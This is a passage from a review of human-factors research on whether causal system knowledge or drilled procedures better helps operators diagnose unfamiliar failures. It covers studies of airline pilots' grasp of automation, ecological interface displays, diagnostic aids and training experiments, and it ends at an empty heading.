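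Kieras found some signs of overconfidence among people with broad technical knowledge. In a separate study, electronics experts often tried to set up an unfamiliar laboratory instrument after reading only the task statement. Many plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and then spent a long time trying to make it work.

Kieras recommends drilling procedures until they are automatic for someone who will operate one piece of equipment under stress, and considers general understanding more useful to maintenance workers who deal with many kinds of equipment. Emergency crews resemble both groups. They know their own plant and work under stress, but they have no drilled procedure for an unfamiliar failure.

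### What pilots know about their automation

The people in these experiments had never seen the panel before, so supporters of procedures could reply that professionals pick up the causal knowledge they need at work. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined how much airline pilots know about the flight management system, the automation that can keep an aircraft to the route, heights and speeds the pilots have entered.

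Twenty pilots took part. Fourteen had flown the Boeing 737-300 in service, and the other six were finishing their training for it. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on a trainer with working cockpit instruments. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and the air traffic controller. Sarter and Woods built tasks and a failure into the flight and asked questions during quiet stretches, so that pilots had to draw on their knowledge while flying the aircraft.

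Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route. On seven other items, more than 14 showed gaps in their knowledge. These items included unusual events, such as abandoning a take-off, and questions about what the automation would do next.

The question about abandoning a take-off shows why such gaps could matter. During the take-off run, the autothrottle, which controls the engines' thrust, pushes the throttles forward to take-off power. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so a pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots has to disconnect it. When Sarter and Woods asked how to stop at that speed, 16 of the 20 pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines' thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. When asked about it directly, three realised they had left it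 out and two more said they might hold the throttles back by hand.

The other four pilots disconnected the autothrottle at once. Three understood the reason, but the fourth only believed this was standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected. That pilot would have stopped just as safely as the other three.

Sarter and Woods also simulated the loss of the glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. They cut it off at about 3,000 feet, after the automation had begun following it. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the glideslope indications had disappeared. Just over half of the pilots could say what the loss would mean, and 15 per cent knew how the effects would differ below 1,500 feet.

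In another test, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to turn and change height to avoid other traffic. Seven did not know how. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. In a real encounter, a pilot might not have time to find out which ones worked.

Experience made a clear difference on only three tasks. On one of them, nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the automation would do if they asked for too steep a climb, but none of the six newcomers did. Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots become proficient in a limited set of methods and rely on those. One pilot said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Many pilots may not realise there are gaps in their knowledge, because the situations that would expose them are rare and the displays give pilots little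 help in learning from those situations.

Three pilots knew what the autothrottle was doing during take-off but did not use that knowledge when they described how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. It resembles a difficulty Rouse and Morris saw in earlier training experiments. Sarter and Woods recommend teaching pilots about the automation in the situations where they will need it, with practice in switching between modes. They also want airlines to continue this training for experienced pilots.

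The experiment found gaps in pilots' causal knowledge, but it did not measure the effect of filling them because it had no better-trained group. An airline could also close some of the gaps with a procedure, such as requiring pilots to disconnect the autothrottle when they abandon a take-off, though this would not help in other situations.

### Explaining why the automation did that

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation had worked properly but surprised the crew. They analysed 178 usable questionnaires. Each pilot read three of five short scenarios and listed as many possible explanations as they could. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations of a scenario were all sound.

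| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots with consistently sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway | It approached the beam too sharply, too fast or too close to the transmitter to turn in time | 83% |
| Ignored a new altitude and kept climbing | The automation had already switched to the mode for capturing the previous altitude, and was not accepting new instructions | 49% |
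| Ignored a turn selected just after take-off | The automation does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Did not turn towards a newly assigned runway | The change had left a gap in the stored flight plan, so the aircraft kept its last heading | 29% |
| Missed a height restriction during a programmed descent | Meeting it depended on the aircraft's position, height and speed, through a calculation hidden from the pilots | 21% |

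Pilots did best at explaining why the aircraft overshot the runway's radio beam, which also happens in manual flight when someone approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle. They did less well when the explanation was a rule with no counterpart in manual flight, and worst when the computer was using data they could not easily see. Mauro and colleagues accepted answers that named the right cause without saying how it produced the behaviour, so fewer pilots may have understood the whole mechanism than were marked correct.

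The quality of pilots' explanations was not significantly related to their rank, flight hours, years of flying, time in automated aircraft or source of training, even though the captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. Pilots who considered the flight management system predictable gave better explanations overall, though they may have found it predictable because they already understood it. Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training does not reliably produce a deep understanding of the automation. They blame courses that try to make the automation seem simpler by teaching only a few fixed procedures.

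They do not want pilots to learn the engineering. Instead, they propose that pilots learn the answers to four questions for each mode. For the autothrottle during take-off, the answers would be roughly as follows:

1. **What is it controlling?** The thrust of the engines.
2. **What data is it using?** The aircraft's speed, among other things.
3. **What target is it pursuing?** The take-off thrust calculated by the flight computer, even if the pilots have set a marker on the engine display to a different value.
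4. **What will it do when it reaches the target, or fails to?** It will keep the throttles at take-off thrust, and from 64 knots it will let the pilots move them by hand.

A pilot who knows these answers can work out that the autothrottle will undo a manual reduction in thrust at 40 knots. This knowledge therefore meets Kieras's condition that people should be able to infer the exact steps from it, and it is about as detailed as a block diagram.

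The question about data can help pilots recognise coupling. If a mode gets its height from the captain's radio altimeter, a fault in that instrument can make working automation behave strangely. The fourth question would have helped with the change of runway, where the aircraft kept its last heading because it had no continuous route to follow. But Mauro and colleagues did not train anyone in this study, so it cannot show whether learning the answers would help pilots handle such events better.

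### Explaining on paper and diagnosing in flight

Explaining an event on a questionnaire is a different task from diagnosing it in flight. Pilots answering a questionnaire already know that something unexpected has happened, which they would have to notice for themselves in the air. They also see the relevant facts without most of the irrelevant ones, and they can concentrate on the explanation without having to fly the aircraft or answer a controller.

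Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, accepts that pilots need more than a correct mental model. They also have to know where to find current information, look at it, interpret it correctly and combine it with what they know about the automation. The pilots who took minutes to notice the lost glideslope were having trouble before they could try to explain it. Mauro therefore treats poor training and poor use of information in flight as separate problems that need different remedies.

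This objection makes the questionnaire results more worrying in one respect, because a pilot who cannot explain an event with the facts laid out on a page will probably find that harder while flying. But pilots in a cockpit can consult displays, change a setting and watch what happens. Mauro and colleagues also warned the pilots that some scenarios might involve automation unlike that in their own aircraft. And pilots may not need the explanation straight away. When the automation does not make a selected turn, they can often disconnect it and make the turn by hand, then look for the reason once the aircraft is clear of the hill.

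## The case for putting the causal structure on the display

Some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied knew what the autothrottle would do but did not use that knowledge. Teaching it to them again might not have helped, but a cockpit display showing what the autothrottle was about to do could have reminded them.

Supporters of displays that show the causal structure agree that operators need causal information in an unfamiliar failure, but don't want them to have to rely on memory. A display can show many causal links at once, along with current readings, which training cannot provide. Designers also need to work out the causal structure only once, whereas instructors must teach it to every operator.

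These aids differ in how much of the reasoning they leave to the operator. Some displays only show how the parts of a plant depend on one another, while some programs name the likely fault.

### Ecological interface design

A typical control-room screen shows a diagram of pipes and vessels with a reading beside each part. An operator who suspects a leak has to pick out the right readings, remember how they should relate and do the arithmetic. In Vicente and Rasmussen's theory of ecological interface design, the designer draws those relations on the screen so that the operator can see when they no longer hold.

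The designer first describes the plant at Rasmussen's five levels, from purpose down to physical form. For anything on one level, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. Researchers have often tested the theory on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated reservoirs. Each stream has a pump and three valves. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in each to meet demand. The five levels look roughly like this:

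| Level | What it contains in DURESS |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Both reservoirs at the right temperature and meeting the demand for water |
| Flows of mass and energy | The water and heat that enter, stay in and leave each reservoir |
| Standard functions | Moving water along each stream and heating each reservoir |
| Physical workings | The settings of the pumps, valves and heaters |
| Physical form | The appearance and position of the parts |

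Each stream supplies both reservoirs, so a fault in one stream can disrupt both. Suppose the valve at the head of a stream is set to open but is blocked. On a diagram that shows only settings, the operator sees problems in both reservoirs but nothing wrong with the valve. An ecological display also has a bar showing that the flow through the valve has dropped to zero. The operator can trace the missing water from the valve to both reservoirs without having to remember how the pipes run.

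### How a mass balance reveals a leak

Water that enters a reservoir must either stay in it or leave. Over any period, therefore:

change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose a reservoir holds 600 litres, with 10 litres a second flowing in and 7 flowing out. The volume should rise by 3 litres a second and reach 660 litres after 20 seconds. If it has reached only 620, then 40 litres are missing, and water is escaping at 2 litres a second.

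Each of these readings could look normal on its own. The flows match the valve settings, and the reservoir is filling, so no low-level alarm sounds. The operator can find the leak only by comparing the readings.

*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) tested a display that makes this comparison easier. A bar across the top of a rectangle shows inflow, a bar across the bottom shows outflow, and the volume appears at the side. A line joins the ends of the two bars. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same. If inflow is greater, the line slopes like the side of a funnel, and the volume should rise at a rate that depends on the slope.

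In the example, the slope of the line shows that the reservoir should be filling quickly, but the volume is rising slowly. The operator doesn't have to do any arithmetic but still has to notice that the volume is rising too slowly for the slope. A similar graphic shows the heat entering, stored in and leaving the reservoir, and another shows how volume and stored heat together determine the temperature.

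### What the DURESS experiments found

Vicente compared this display with a plain diagram of the same plant, which showed the component settings and each reservoir's temperature, volume and demand. The participants were 24 graduate students, 12 in mechanical or nuclear engineering and 12 who had never majored in science or engineering. They watched sequences of 25 to 30 seconds. In some, the plant worked normally. In others, a reservoir leaked, a valve became blocked or the temperature of the incoming water changed. The rest were scrambled and broke the laws of physics.

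Participants diagnosed the plant's condition significantly better with the ecological display, whether Vicente scored them on recognising impossible sequences, recognising faults or identifying exactly what had happened.

Vicente's main analysis found no significant difference in how much the engineering students and the other participants benefited from the ecological display. But with that display, 11 of the 12 engineering students were better at identifying exactly what had happened, compared with seven of the 12 others. People who already understand the physics may gain more from seeing it displayed, although the groups were too small to be sure.

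The ecological display also showed more information than the plain diagram, with 34 variables rather than 16. With the plain diagram, participants could see that a valve was open but not whether water was flowing through it, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra readings. Another experiment, on detecting and diagnosing sensor failures, suggests that arrangement matters too. Its most integrated display contained no more data than the others but showed how the data were related, and participants diagnosed failures fastest and most accurately with it. However, they detected failures fastest with a less integrated display.

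Vicente's participants only watched the plant and had little time to get used to the displays. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month experiment in which people controlled an interactive version, DURESS II. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the group with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster, although individuals differed substantially. Both groups had months to learn their displays, so the advantage probably did not arise because one display was easier to learn.

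Operators may also learn from such a display. Borst, Visser and colleagues point to studies in which students gained skill and knowledge after using an ecological display for six months, though the studies also reported limitations. If operators learn this way, the display could partly replace the experience that Bainbridge thought they would lose when they no longer ran the process by hand.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

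DURESS is much simpler than a power station, and most of its users have been students. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a full simulator of the crews' own nuclear plant. The displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six people operating that side.

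The researchers compared the ecological displays with computer versions of the plant's original wall panels, and with an improved version that added small trend graphs and some other graphics. Each crew faced six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the failures in only three of them. Experts listed in advance what a good operator would do, and an observer awarded up to three points for each item on the list. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

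The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm, in the scenarios that no procedure covered. After the alarm, the differences between the displays were negligible, even though the theory predicts that ecological displays help people solve unfamiliar problems.

One reason may be that a mass balance can go wrong long before any single reading reaches its alarm limit. The display can then help an operator notice an unforeseen failure early, but the operator still has to work out a response. Six operators are also too few to rule out a modest benefit later in the scenarios. The crews had about seven hours of training for the experiment, much less than they had spent with the plant's usual displays.

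The researchers also found that the ecological displays improved operators' awareness of what the plant was doing, but only in scenarios where operators could not rely on procedures. They recommended combining ecological displays with ones designed for specific tasks. A crew following a written procedure needs to find the next reading quickly, and a picture of the whole energy balance may not help with that.

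### A help facility for naval engineers

Causal information can help operators without a redesign of the whole control room. In *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid in performance*, Raaijmakers and Verduyn (1996) tested engineers from the control centres of Dutch navy frigates on unfamiliar faults.

In their first experiment, Raaijmakers and Verduyn found a correlation of 0.85 between engineers' system knowledge and the number of problems they solved. Differences in knowledge could therefore account statistically for about 72 per cent of the variation in problems solved. However, ability or experience might have contributed to both, and performance also differed with the engineers' level of formal education.

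The second experiment supplied the missing knowledge through a simple help facility, which raised the share of problems solved from 62 to 89 per cent. Electrical and mechanical engineers improved by the same amount, although the electrical engineers did slightly better overall.

Raaijmakers and Verduyn concluded that Morris and Rouse had underestimated the importance of system knowledge. The results make it hard to maintain that such knowledge is useless in diagnosis, but they don't show that it is more useful than diagnostic procedures, because neither experiment compared the two. PLANT's simplicity may also explain why the results differ from the PLANT results.

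The improvement from 62 to 89 per cent is good evidence for supplying causal information during a failure. But the participants were working engineers who could already solve most of the problems without help. The help facility filled gaps in their knowledge, and someone with much larger gaps might not have known what to look up or how to apply it. The study counted the problems solved, so it also does not show whether an engineer could use the help while keeping a damaged ship running.

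### When extra information gets in the way

*Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts* (Staderman, 2003) tested on-screen help with a simple control panel based on Kieras and Bovair's. One group had only the panel. A second also saw a model of how the panel's parts worked together, and a third saw the panel with directions superimposed to show which controls to use. Two more groups worked through an interactive version of the model, one with directions and one without.

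The people with only the panel were fastest and made the fewest errors. Staderman had expected the people with the panel and directions to do best on both measures.

This result counts against on-screen procedures as much as against on-screen causal models. The panel was simple, and participants also received written operating instructions, so the on-screen additions may have given them more to look at but little information they needed. The result is less relevant to a reactor or a refinery, where operators cannot learn how the parts depend on one another by trying a few switches.

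This result also differs from Kieras's, perhaps because his participants studied the panel's connections beforehand. A diagram may be more useful when people study it in advance than when it divides their attention during the task, although the experiments differed in too many ways to settle this. A designer could at least hide the causal information until the operator asks for it, as in a help facility.

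### Programs that propose a diagnosis

Operators may need more than a diagram when several things go wrong at once. *Fault management in supervisory control* describes an experiment in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances in simulated ship systems. Some of the disturbances were false alarms, which slowed the students down. The students also tended to deal with one disturbance at a time, which made it harder to handle faults that spread from one subsystem to another.

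A program can watch all the subsystems together and suggest what links the symptoms. But *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, which tested such a program on a simulated nuclear plant, warns that it could make operators perform worse. They may have too little to do if they only follow its advice, or too much if they have to understand and check one more system.

Lorenz et al. tested how much fault management a program should take over, using a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. At the lowest level of automation, the program guided the operator through a search for the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the highest level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The support failed completely in 10 per cent of the trials.

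When the program worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and felt less busy. When it failed, the time they took to identify a fault increased more at the middle level than at the highest. Lorenz et al. found that people at the highest level had used the time they saved on recovery to examine the plant's readings, which left them better prepared to take over. The result depends on operators using their spare time this way and on a display that makes the relevant readings easy to find.

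A second experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control* also suggests that operators benefit from looking at the readings. Thirty maritime students used one of two diagnostic aids that gave the same advice. One aid required them to enter the values of the symptoms. The other told them directly what to do, and the students who used it made more incorrect interventions. Entering the symptoms made students look at the evidence, which may have helped them apply the advice correctly.

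After the researchers removed the aids, the two groups did not differ measurably in how well they handled faults. Students who had entered the symptoms still searched in a more structured way, so that aid may have taught them something about method.

### Telling a wrong diagnosis from a right one

An aid that gives a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than one that stops working, because the wrong diagnosis gives operators a reason to stop looking for the fault. When an aid stops working, they at least know they have to find the fault themselves.

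An experiment with 45 people compared the two kinds of failure. Participants spent three and a half hours learning to run a simulated process with an automatic aid. For one group the aid was always right, for another it sometimes named the wrong fault, and for a third it sometimes missed a fault. A week later, everyone worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure.

Participants made many more errors by relying on the aid when it named the wrong fault than when it missed one. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were especially likely to rely on it when its diagnosis failed. Learning that an aid can miss faults apparently did not teach them to question the faults it reported. The differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test, so their earlier experience affected trust only briefly.

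Practice with a faulty aid may therefore not be enough, and operators may need some way to check each diagnosis. They could check some diagnoses without causal knowledge, as in the closed tank from the start of this discussion. The cooling filter is clogged, the liquid is warming, and the vent is fully open. If an aid reports that the vent has stuck shut, an operator can reject the diagnosis by looking at the vent's position. The aid could even list the readings to expect if its diagnosis is correct, so that the operator only has to compare them with the instruments.

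Now suppose the aid reports that heat from outside is warming the tank. The temperature, pressure and vent position fit this diagnosis, but they also fit a clogged filter. The flow of cooling water would show which is right, yet an operator has little reason to check it unless they know that it affects the pressure. The aid could list other possible faults and the readings that distinguish them, but then the operator would have to trust that the list was complete. An operator without causal knowledge can therefore catch a diagnosis that conflicts with the readings in front of them, but will have much more trouble catching a wrong one that fits them.

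An AI assistant trained on records of past faults may be harder to check if it cannot show the causal steps behind its proposal. An ecological display could help by letting the operator compare the proposal with the state of the system. An air traffic control experiment tested this idea with 16 students and staff from an aerospace engineering faculty. They received advice on how to keep aircraft apart, which they believed came from a computer. A diagram showed which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft into conflict with others. In some runs, one aircraft reported its position 7.5 nautical miles behind where radar showed it, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

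Half the participants could click on a conflict zone in the diagram to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. In complex traffic, this group was significantly better at identifying the faulty position report. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong advice, and both often accepted it. Many participants accepted advice because this let them take manual control of the aircraft, so accepting it did not always mean they believed it. Others noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the error, and concluded that the advice was merely inefficient.

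The researchers chose participants who already knew how the diagram worked and what information it used, because people need training and a good understanding of an ecological display before they can use it well. The experiment therefore shows that clearer links can help informed people diagnose bad data, but it did not test how well uninformed people would do.

The EU's AI Act also requires some understanding from the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water. Under Article 14, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but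 in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

Article 14 concerns the overseer's understanding of the AI system, which is different from understanding the plant. An operator might know exactly how often an aid makes mistakes and still be unable to tell whether its current diagnosis is wrong.

### When the sensors fail

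If a sensor fails, a causal display may show a convincing picture of something that is not happening, much as a misleading indicator helped confuse the crew at Three Mile Island. Operators who had learned to trust the display might be worse off than those used to checking individual readings.

In the leak example, the same 40 litres would appear to be missing if the inflow meter read 10 litres a second when only 8 were entering. A faulty level gauge could produce the same mismatch. The mass balance shows that something is wrong, but cannot by itself show whether the fault is in the reservoir or the instruments.

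An operator can often tell a bad sensor from a leak by checking another balance. Suppose one stream in DURESS divides into two branches, whose meters read 5 and 4 litres a second. The pump that feeds them should be delivering 9. If the pump's meter reads 7, one of the stream's three meters is probably wrong. If it reads 9, the three readings are consistent, which makes a leak in the reservoir more likely. A display that shows several such relations can therefore help operators detect a bad sensor, provided they know that one can cause a mismatch.

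Putting the causal structure on the display helps only if the plant has enough instruments. One experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram, both when the plant had all the sensors the ecological display could use and when it had only the minimum. With full instrumentation, people diagnosed failures best using the ecological display. With minimal instrumentation, people using it did slightly worse than those using the conventional diagram, though the difference was not statistically significant.

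Designers who have too few sensors may have to calculate the missing values, for example by estimating a flow from a pump's setting and the positions of the valves. The estimate is reasonable while everything works, but if a valve becomes blocked, the display will show water flowing where there is none. The operator needs to know which values are measured and which are estimated, and the designer can mark the difference on the screen.

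The law of conservation of mass applies even to leaks that nobody foresaw, which gives a display based on it an advantage over a procedure written for a particular fault. But extra sensors do not help with connections that the designer has left out. If two pumps share an electrical supply and the display shows only the water, an operator who sees both pumps stop will find nothing on the screen that connects them. If the screens run on the same supply, they may go dark too, and the operator will have to rely on memory and whatever is on paper.

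## Whether causal knowledge helps with unfamiliar failures: the training experiments

The three positions differ on whether causal knowledge helps operators handle failures they have never practised, whether operators can use it while alarms are sounding and the plant is getting worse, and whether a lack of it decided the outcome of real accidents. Training experiments mainly address the first question. Researchers teach one group how a system works and another group its procedures, then give both a fault that neither has practised.

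The evidence so far is mixed. Teaching people principles made no difference to diagnosis in PLANT, but the Dutch naval engineers who knew their systems best solved the most problems. Kieras and Bovair tested only faults that people had practised. A simulated spacecraft cabin is a harder test because it has several automatic subsystems that disturb one another.

### Five coupled controllers

Sauer and colleagues used this simulator, the Cabin Air Management System, in the life-support experiment mentioned earlier. Its automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. For example, the temperature must stay between 18.5 and 23°C, and the pressure between 970 and 1,040 millibars.

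If the valve that lets nitrogen into the cabin sticks open, more gas comes in and the pressure rises. The nitrogen is a cold liquid when it enters, so the temperature falls. It also dilutes the oxygen, so the oxygen reading falls, because the simulator measures oxygen as a percentage of the air. An operator who responds to the low oxygen reading by adding oxygen will push the pressure up further.

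The operator has to keep the five quantities within limits while finding and repairing faults. A repair takes a minute, and the simulator gives no direct sign of whether the diagnosis was right, so the operator has to check the readings afterwards. The operator also has two less important tasks, clicking on alarms as they appear and recording the level of the oxygen tank every three minutes without a reminder. Performance on these two tasks shows how much attention the operator has left over from the main work.

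The 25 participants were students and staff at the University of Hull, mostly engineers and chemists, whom the researchers chose to resemble trainee astronauts. Everyone had about six hours of training and learned the basics of the system in the first session. Thirteen of them then learned to follow a written fault-finding guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected one another, the instructor told them following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system.

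The other 12 practised the same faults, grouped by type. The instructor asked them to predict how each fault would affect the readings, then to explain what had happened, and challenged explanations that did not fit the system. These trainees therefore practised using their causal knowledge, whereas the PLANT trainees mostly had it explained to them. Both groups kept the fault-finding guide during the test.

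Participants had practised some of the test faults. Others were new but of a familiar kind, such as a blocked oxygen valve for people who had practised with a leaking one. In the hardest faults, a component failed together with the control panel for the quantity it affected, and the repair facility stopped working too. Participants then had to control that quantity through another subsystem, for example by letting in nitrogen to make up for a failed cooler.

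### A small difference and a small experiment

Eight months later, 17 of the participants returned for a second test without having practised in between. Ten had learned procedures and seven had learned how the subsystems interact. The overall difference in time out of limits, 3.7 per cent for the system-trained group against 4.6 for the procedure group, hides a pattern:

| Type of fault | System-trained, first test | Procedure-trained, first test | System-trained, after eight months | Procedure-trained, after eight months |
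|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| New, but of a familiar kind | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Component and control panel failing together | 12.4% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Sauer and colleagues predicted that procedural training would work better for practised faults and system training for unpractised ones. The differences in the first test were in the predicted direction, but they could easily be due to chance.

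Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. In this experiment, power ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the analysis. At 12 per cent, an experiment would miss a real effect nearly nine times out of ten. The result is therefore weak evidence that system training makes no difference.

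The time spent out of limits may also understate what the system-trained group had learned. Sauer (1997), in *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, points out that someone could correctly decide to use another subsystem and still push its reading out of limits. For example, letting in nitrogen cools the cabin but also raises the pressure. When the researchers judged the control strategies directly, the system-trained group had a suitable one for an average of 1.4 of the three hardest faults in the first test, compared with 0.2 for the procedure group.

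What participants could explain about handling a fault often did not match what they could do. Sauer compared the two for all 25 participants on these three faults, which gave 75 cases. In 15 of them, the participant could explain how to handle the fault but did not manage to do it. In 11, the participant handled the fault without being able to explain how. A written examination would therefore have given the wrong result about practical ability in about a third of cases.

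### Taking over too much

Sauer and colleagues did not think the small sample was the whole explanation, since the system-trained participants had also taken over too many subsystems and sometimes intervened without good reason. During the hardest faults in the first test, the system-trained group made 1.59 manual control actions a minute, compared with 0.47 in the procedure group.

Some of that activity was necessary, because the automatic controllers could not deal with these faults. But an operator has to keep watching any subsystem under manual control, and in a coupled system each adjustment may disturb other subsystems. Over the two tests, the system-trained group forgot 31 per cent of the tank recordings during the hardest faults, compared with about 9 per cent for the procedure group.

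Sauer and colleagues suspected that causal training had made people overconfident, but they could not test this because they had not measured confidence. The system-trained group had spent hours making predictions and exploring the system, while instructors had repeatedly told the other group to follow the guide. So the system-trained group may have intervened more because its training encouraged intervention, regardless of how confident its members were in their own ability.

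The two explanations suggest different remedies. If overconfidence is the problem, trainees need to see their predictions fail. If the style of training is the problem, an instructor could teach the same couplings and add a rule about how many subsystems to take over at once. Either way, people who understand how subsystems interact still need to learn when not to take over from the automation.

### What people remembered after eight months

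Causal training may have a clearer advantage in how long its effects last. The procedure group took an average of 92 seconds to identify a fault in the first test and 131 seconds eight months later. The system-trained group took 109 seconds in the first test and 113 in the second.

Neither group became significantly less accurate. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the procedure group took longer because they had forgotten some of the steps and had to look them up, although the researchers did not record how often anyone consulted the guide. If that is right, the written procedure helped operators stay accurate but not fast. The extra 40 seconds might not matter in a slow chemical process, but they would to a pilot breathing thin air.

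This result is fragile. Sauer's thesis describes the same retest but gives the procedure group's original time as 113 seconds rather than 92, and reports no significant difference between the two groups in how much they slowed down. The 113 may be a misprint, since the thesis also reports an overall slowing of 20 per cent, which fits 92 better. Even so, the result comes from 17 people and is significant in one account of the data but not in the other.

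The participants' control of the cabin did not decline. Conditions were out of limits 5.2 per cent of the time in the first test and 3.0 per cent in the second. This is surprising because people usually lose skills they do not use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, 1998) combined results from 53 articles and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice.

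All of the improvement in the cabin experiment came from the unpractised faults, mainly the hardest ones. On practised faults, the system was out of limits for about twice as long as before across the two groups combined. Sauer and colleagues think the improvement may be due to the interviews after the first test, in which they asked everyone to work through the hardest faults. This could have prompted participants to think about those faults and shown them that a solution might exist. Participants also seem to have concentrated more on the main task during the hardest faults, and less on responding to alarms.

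In the interviews, the procedure group's score on the six-point scale of system knowledge rose from 0.7 to 1.8 without any further lessons. By the second test, its members had started to learn how the system worked, so the experiment compared people with and without causal knowledge less cleanly than it had at the start.

### Three hours, one of them noisy

The first test lasted three hours, with noise during the middle hour, and the comparison with the retest used only the first hour. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) report on the full session in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*. The system-trained group controlled the cabin better, especially when faults were unfamiliar or complex. The procedure group did better on the less important tasks, and noise impaired it less. Hockey and colleagues concluded that people in safety-critical jobs should learn to use both kinds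 of knowledge.

The hours of training, the length of the session and the timing of the noise all match the experiment with 25 people in Sauer's thesis, so the two articles apparently describe the same participants. The second article therefore doesn't independently confirm what the first only suggested, and a replication with new people is still missing.

The thesis also presents the benefit more cautiously. Over the three hours, conditions were out of limits 3.5 per cent of the time for the system-trained group and 4.1 per cent for the procedure group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The later article may have reached a firmer conclusion by analysing the data differently.

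System training helped, if at all, only with stabilisation. The system-trained group was slower at diagnosis, taking an average of 158 seconds to identify the new faults of a familiar kind, compared with 115 seconds for the procedure group. The groups were about equally accurate. Sauer suggests that the system-trained participants may have checked more carefully before deciding, since they more often opened the repair screen without making a repair.

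The fault-finding guide may explain more of this. It described the symptoms of all the system's faults, apparently including those that participants had not practised. The procedure group had spent its training learning to use the guide and could look up a new fault quickly. If so, many of the "novel" faults were unpractised but covered by the guide, and only the combined component and panel failures were both unpractised and undocumented. The experiment therefore shows how well a procedure can work for a fault that its author foresaw but the operator has never met.

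The noise was a recording of machinery such as drills and power saws, played through headphones at about 80 decibels. Across both groups, participants forgot 12 per cent of tank recordings in the first hour, 20 per cent in the noisy hour and 14 per cent afterwards. Hockey and colleagues found that the procedure group coped better, which may be because reasoning about causes takes up working memory.

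### How-it-works lessons against rules of thumb

Instructors can also teach general rules for finding faults. In a 1977 experiment by Shepherd and others, such rules helped people with new faults, while an account of the plant alone gave no clear advantage. Sauer and colleagues contrast this result with that of a 1988 experiment by Patrick and Haines, which seems to be the opposite.

Patrick and Haines trained two groups to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. One group learned a "technical story" about how the components worked, and the other learned a set of diagnostic rules. Both groups got better at finding faults they had already met. The technical story group did better on new faults of a familiar category, but neither group could diagnose new faults of a different category. Both groups did well when they moved to a second simulated plant with the same kinds of components in a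 different layout.

Shepherd's most successful group had both the rules and the account of the plant, whereas Patrick and Haines taught each group only one or the other. This difference could explain the apparent conflict between the two experiments if rules work well only for people who know enough about the plant to apply them.

Kontogiannis and Linou (2001), in *Making instructions “visible” on the interface*, tested more of the combinations. Two groups learned the theory of a plant and had to discover diagnostic rules for themselves, one of them with a display that highlighted signs of faults. A third group learned ready-made rules, and a fourth learned both the rules and the theory. When the task changed slightly, both groups that had discovered their own rules did better than the group that had learned only ready-made rules.

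When the groups moved to a different plant, the group with theory and the special display still did better than the group with rules alone. It did not differ significantly from the group that had learned both rules and theory. The results suggest that theory is a useful addition to rules, and that a display can provide some of the same guidance as an instructor.

Another experiment compared four kinds of lesson on a simulated mixing plant. One covered the plant's structure, the causal links between its parts and how automatic control can hide a symptom. The others taught rules of thumb, a fixed sequence of checks, or a simple model of how the plant behaved. All four groups became accurate on the original task. When the plant switched to automatic control, the group taught about structure and causal links did better than the groups taught rules or fixed checks. It was also the most accurate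 on a new plant.

The part about automatic control may have been especially useful. In the closed tank, for example, someone who knows only that heat raises the pressure might see a steady pressure and conclude that nothing is wrong, while someone who also knows what the controller is doing would look at the vent.

### Better diagnosis, worse control

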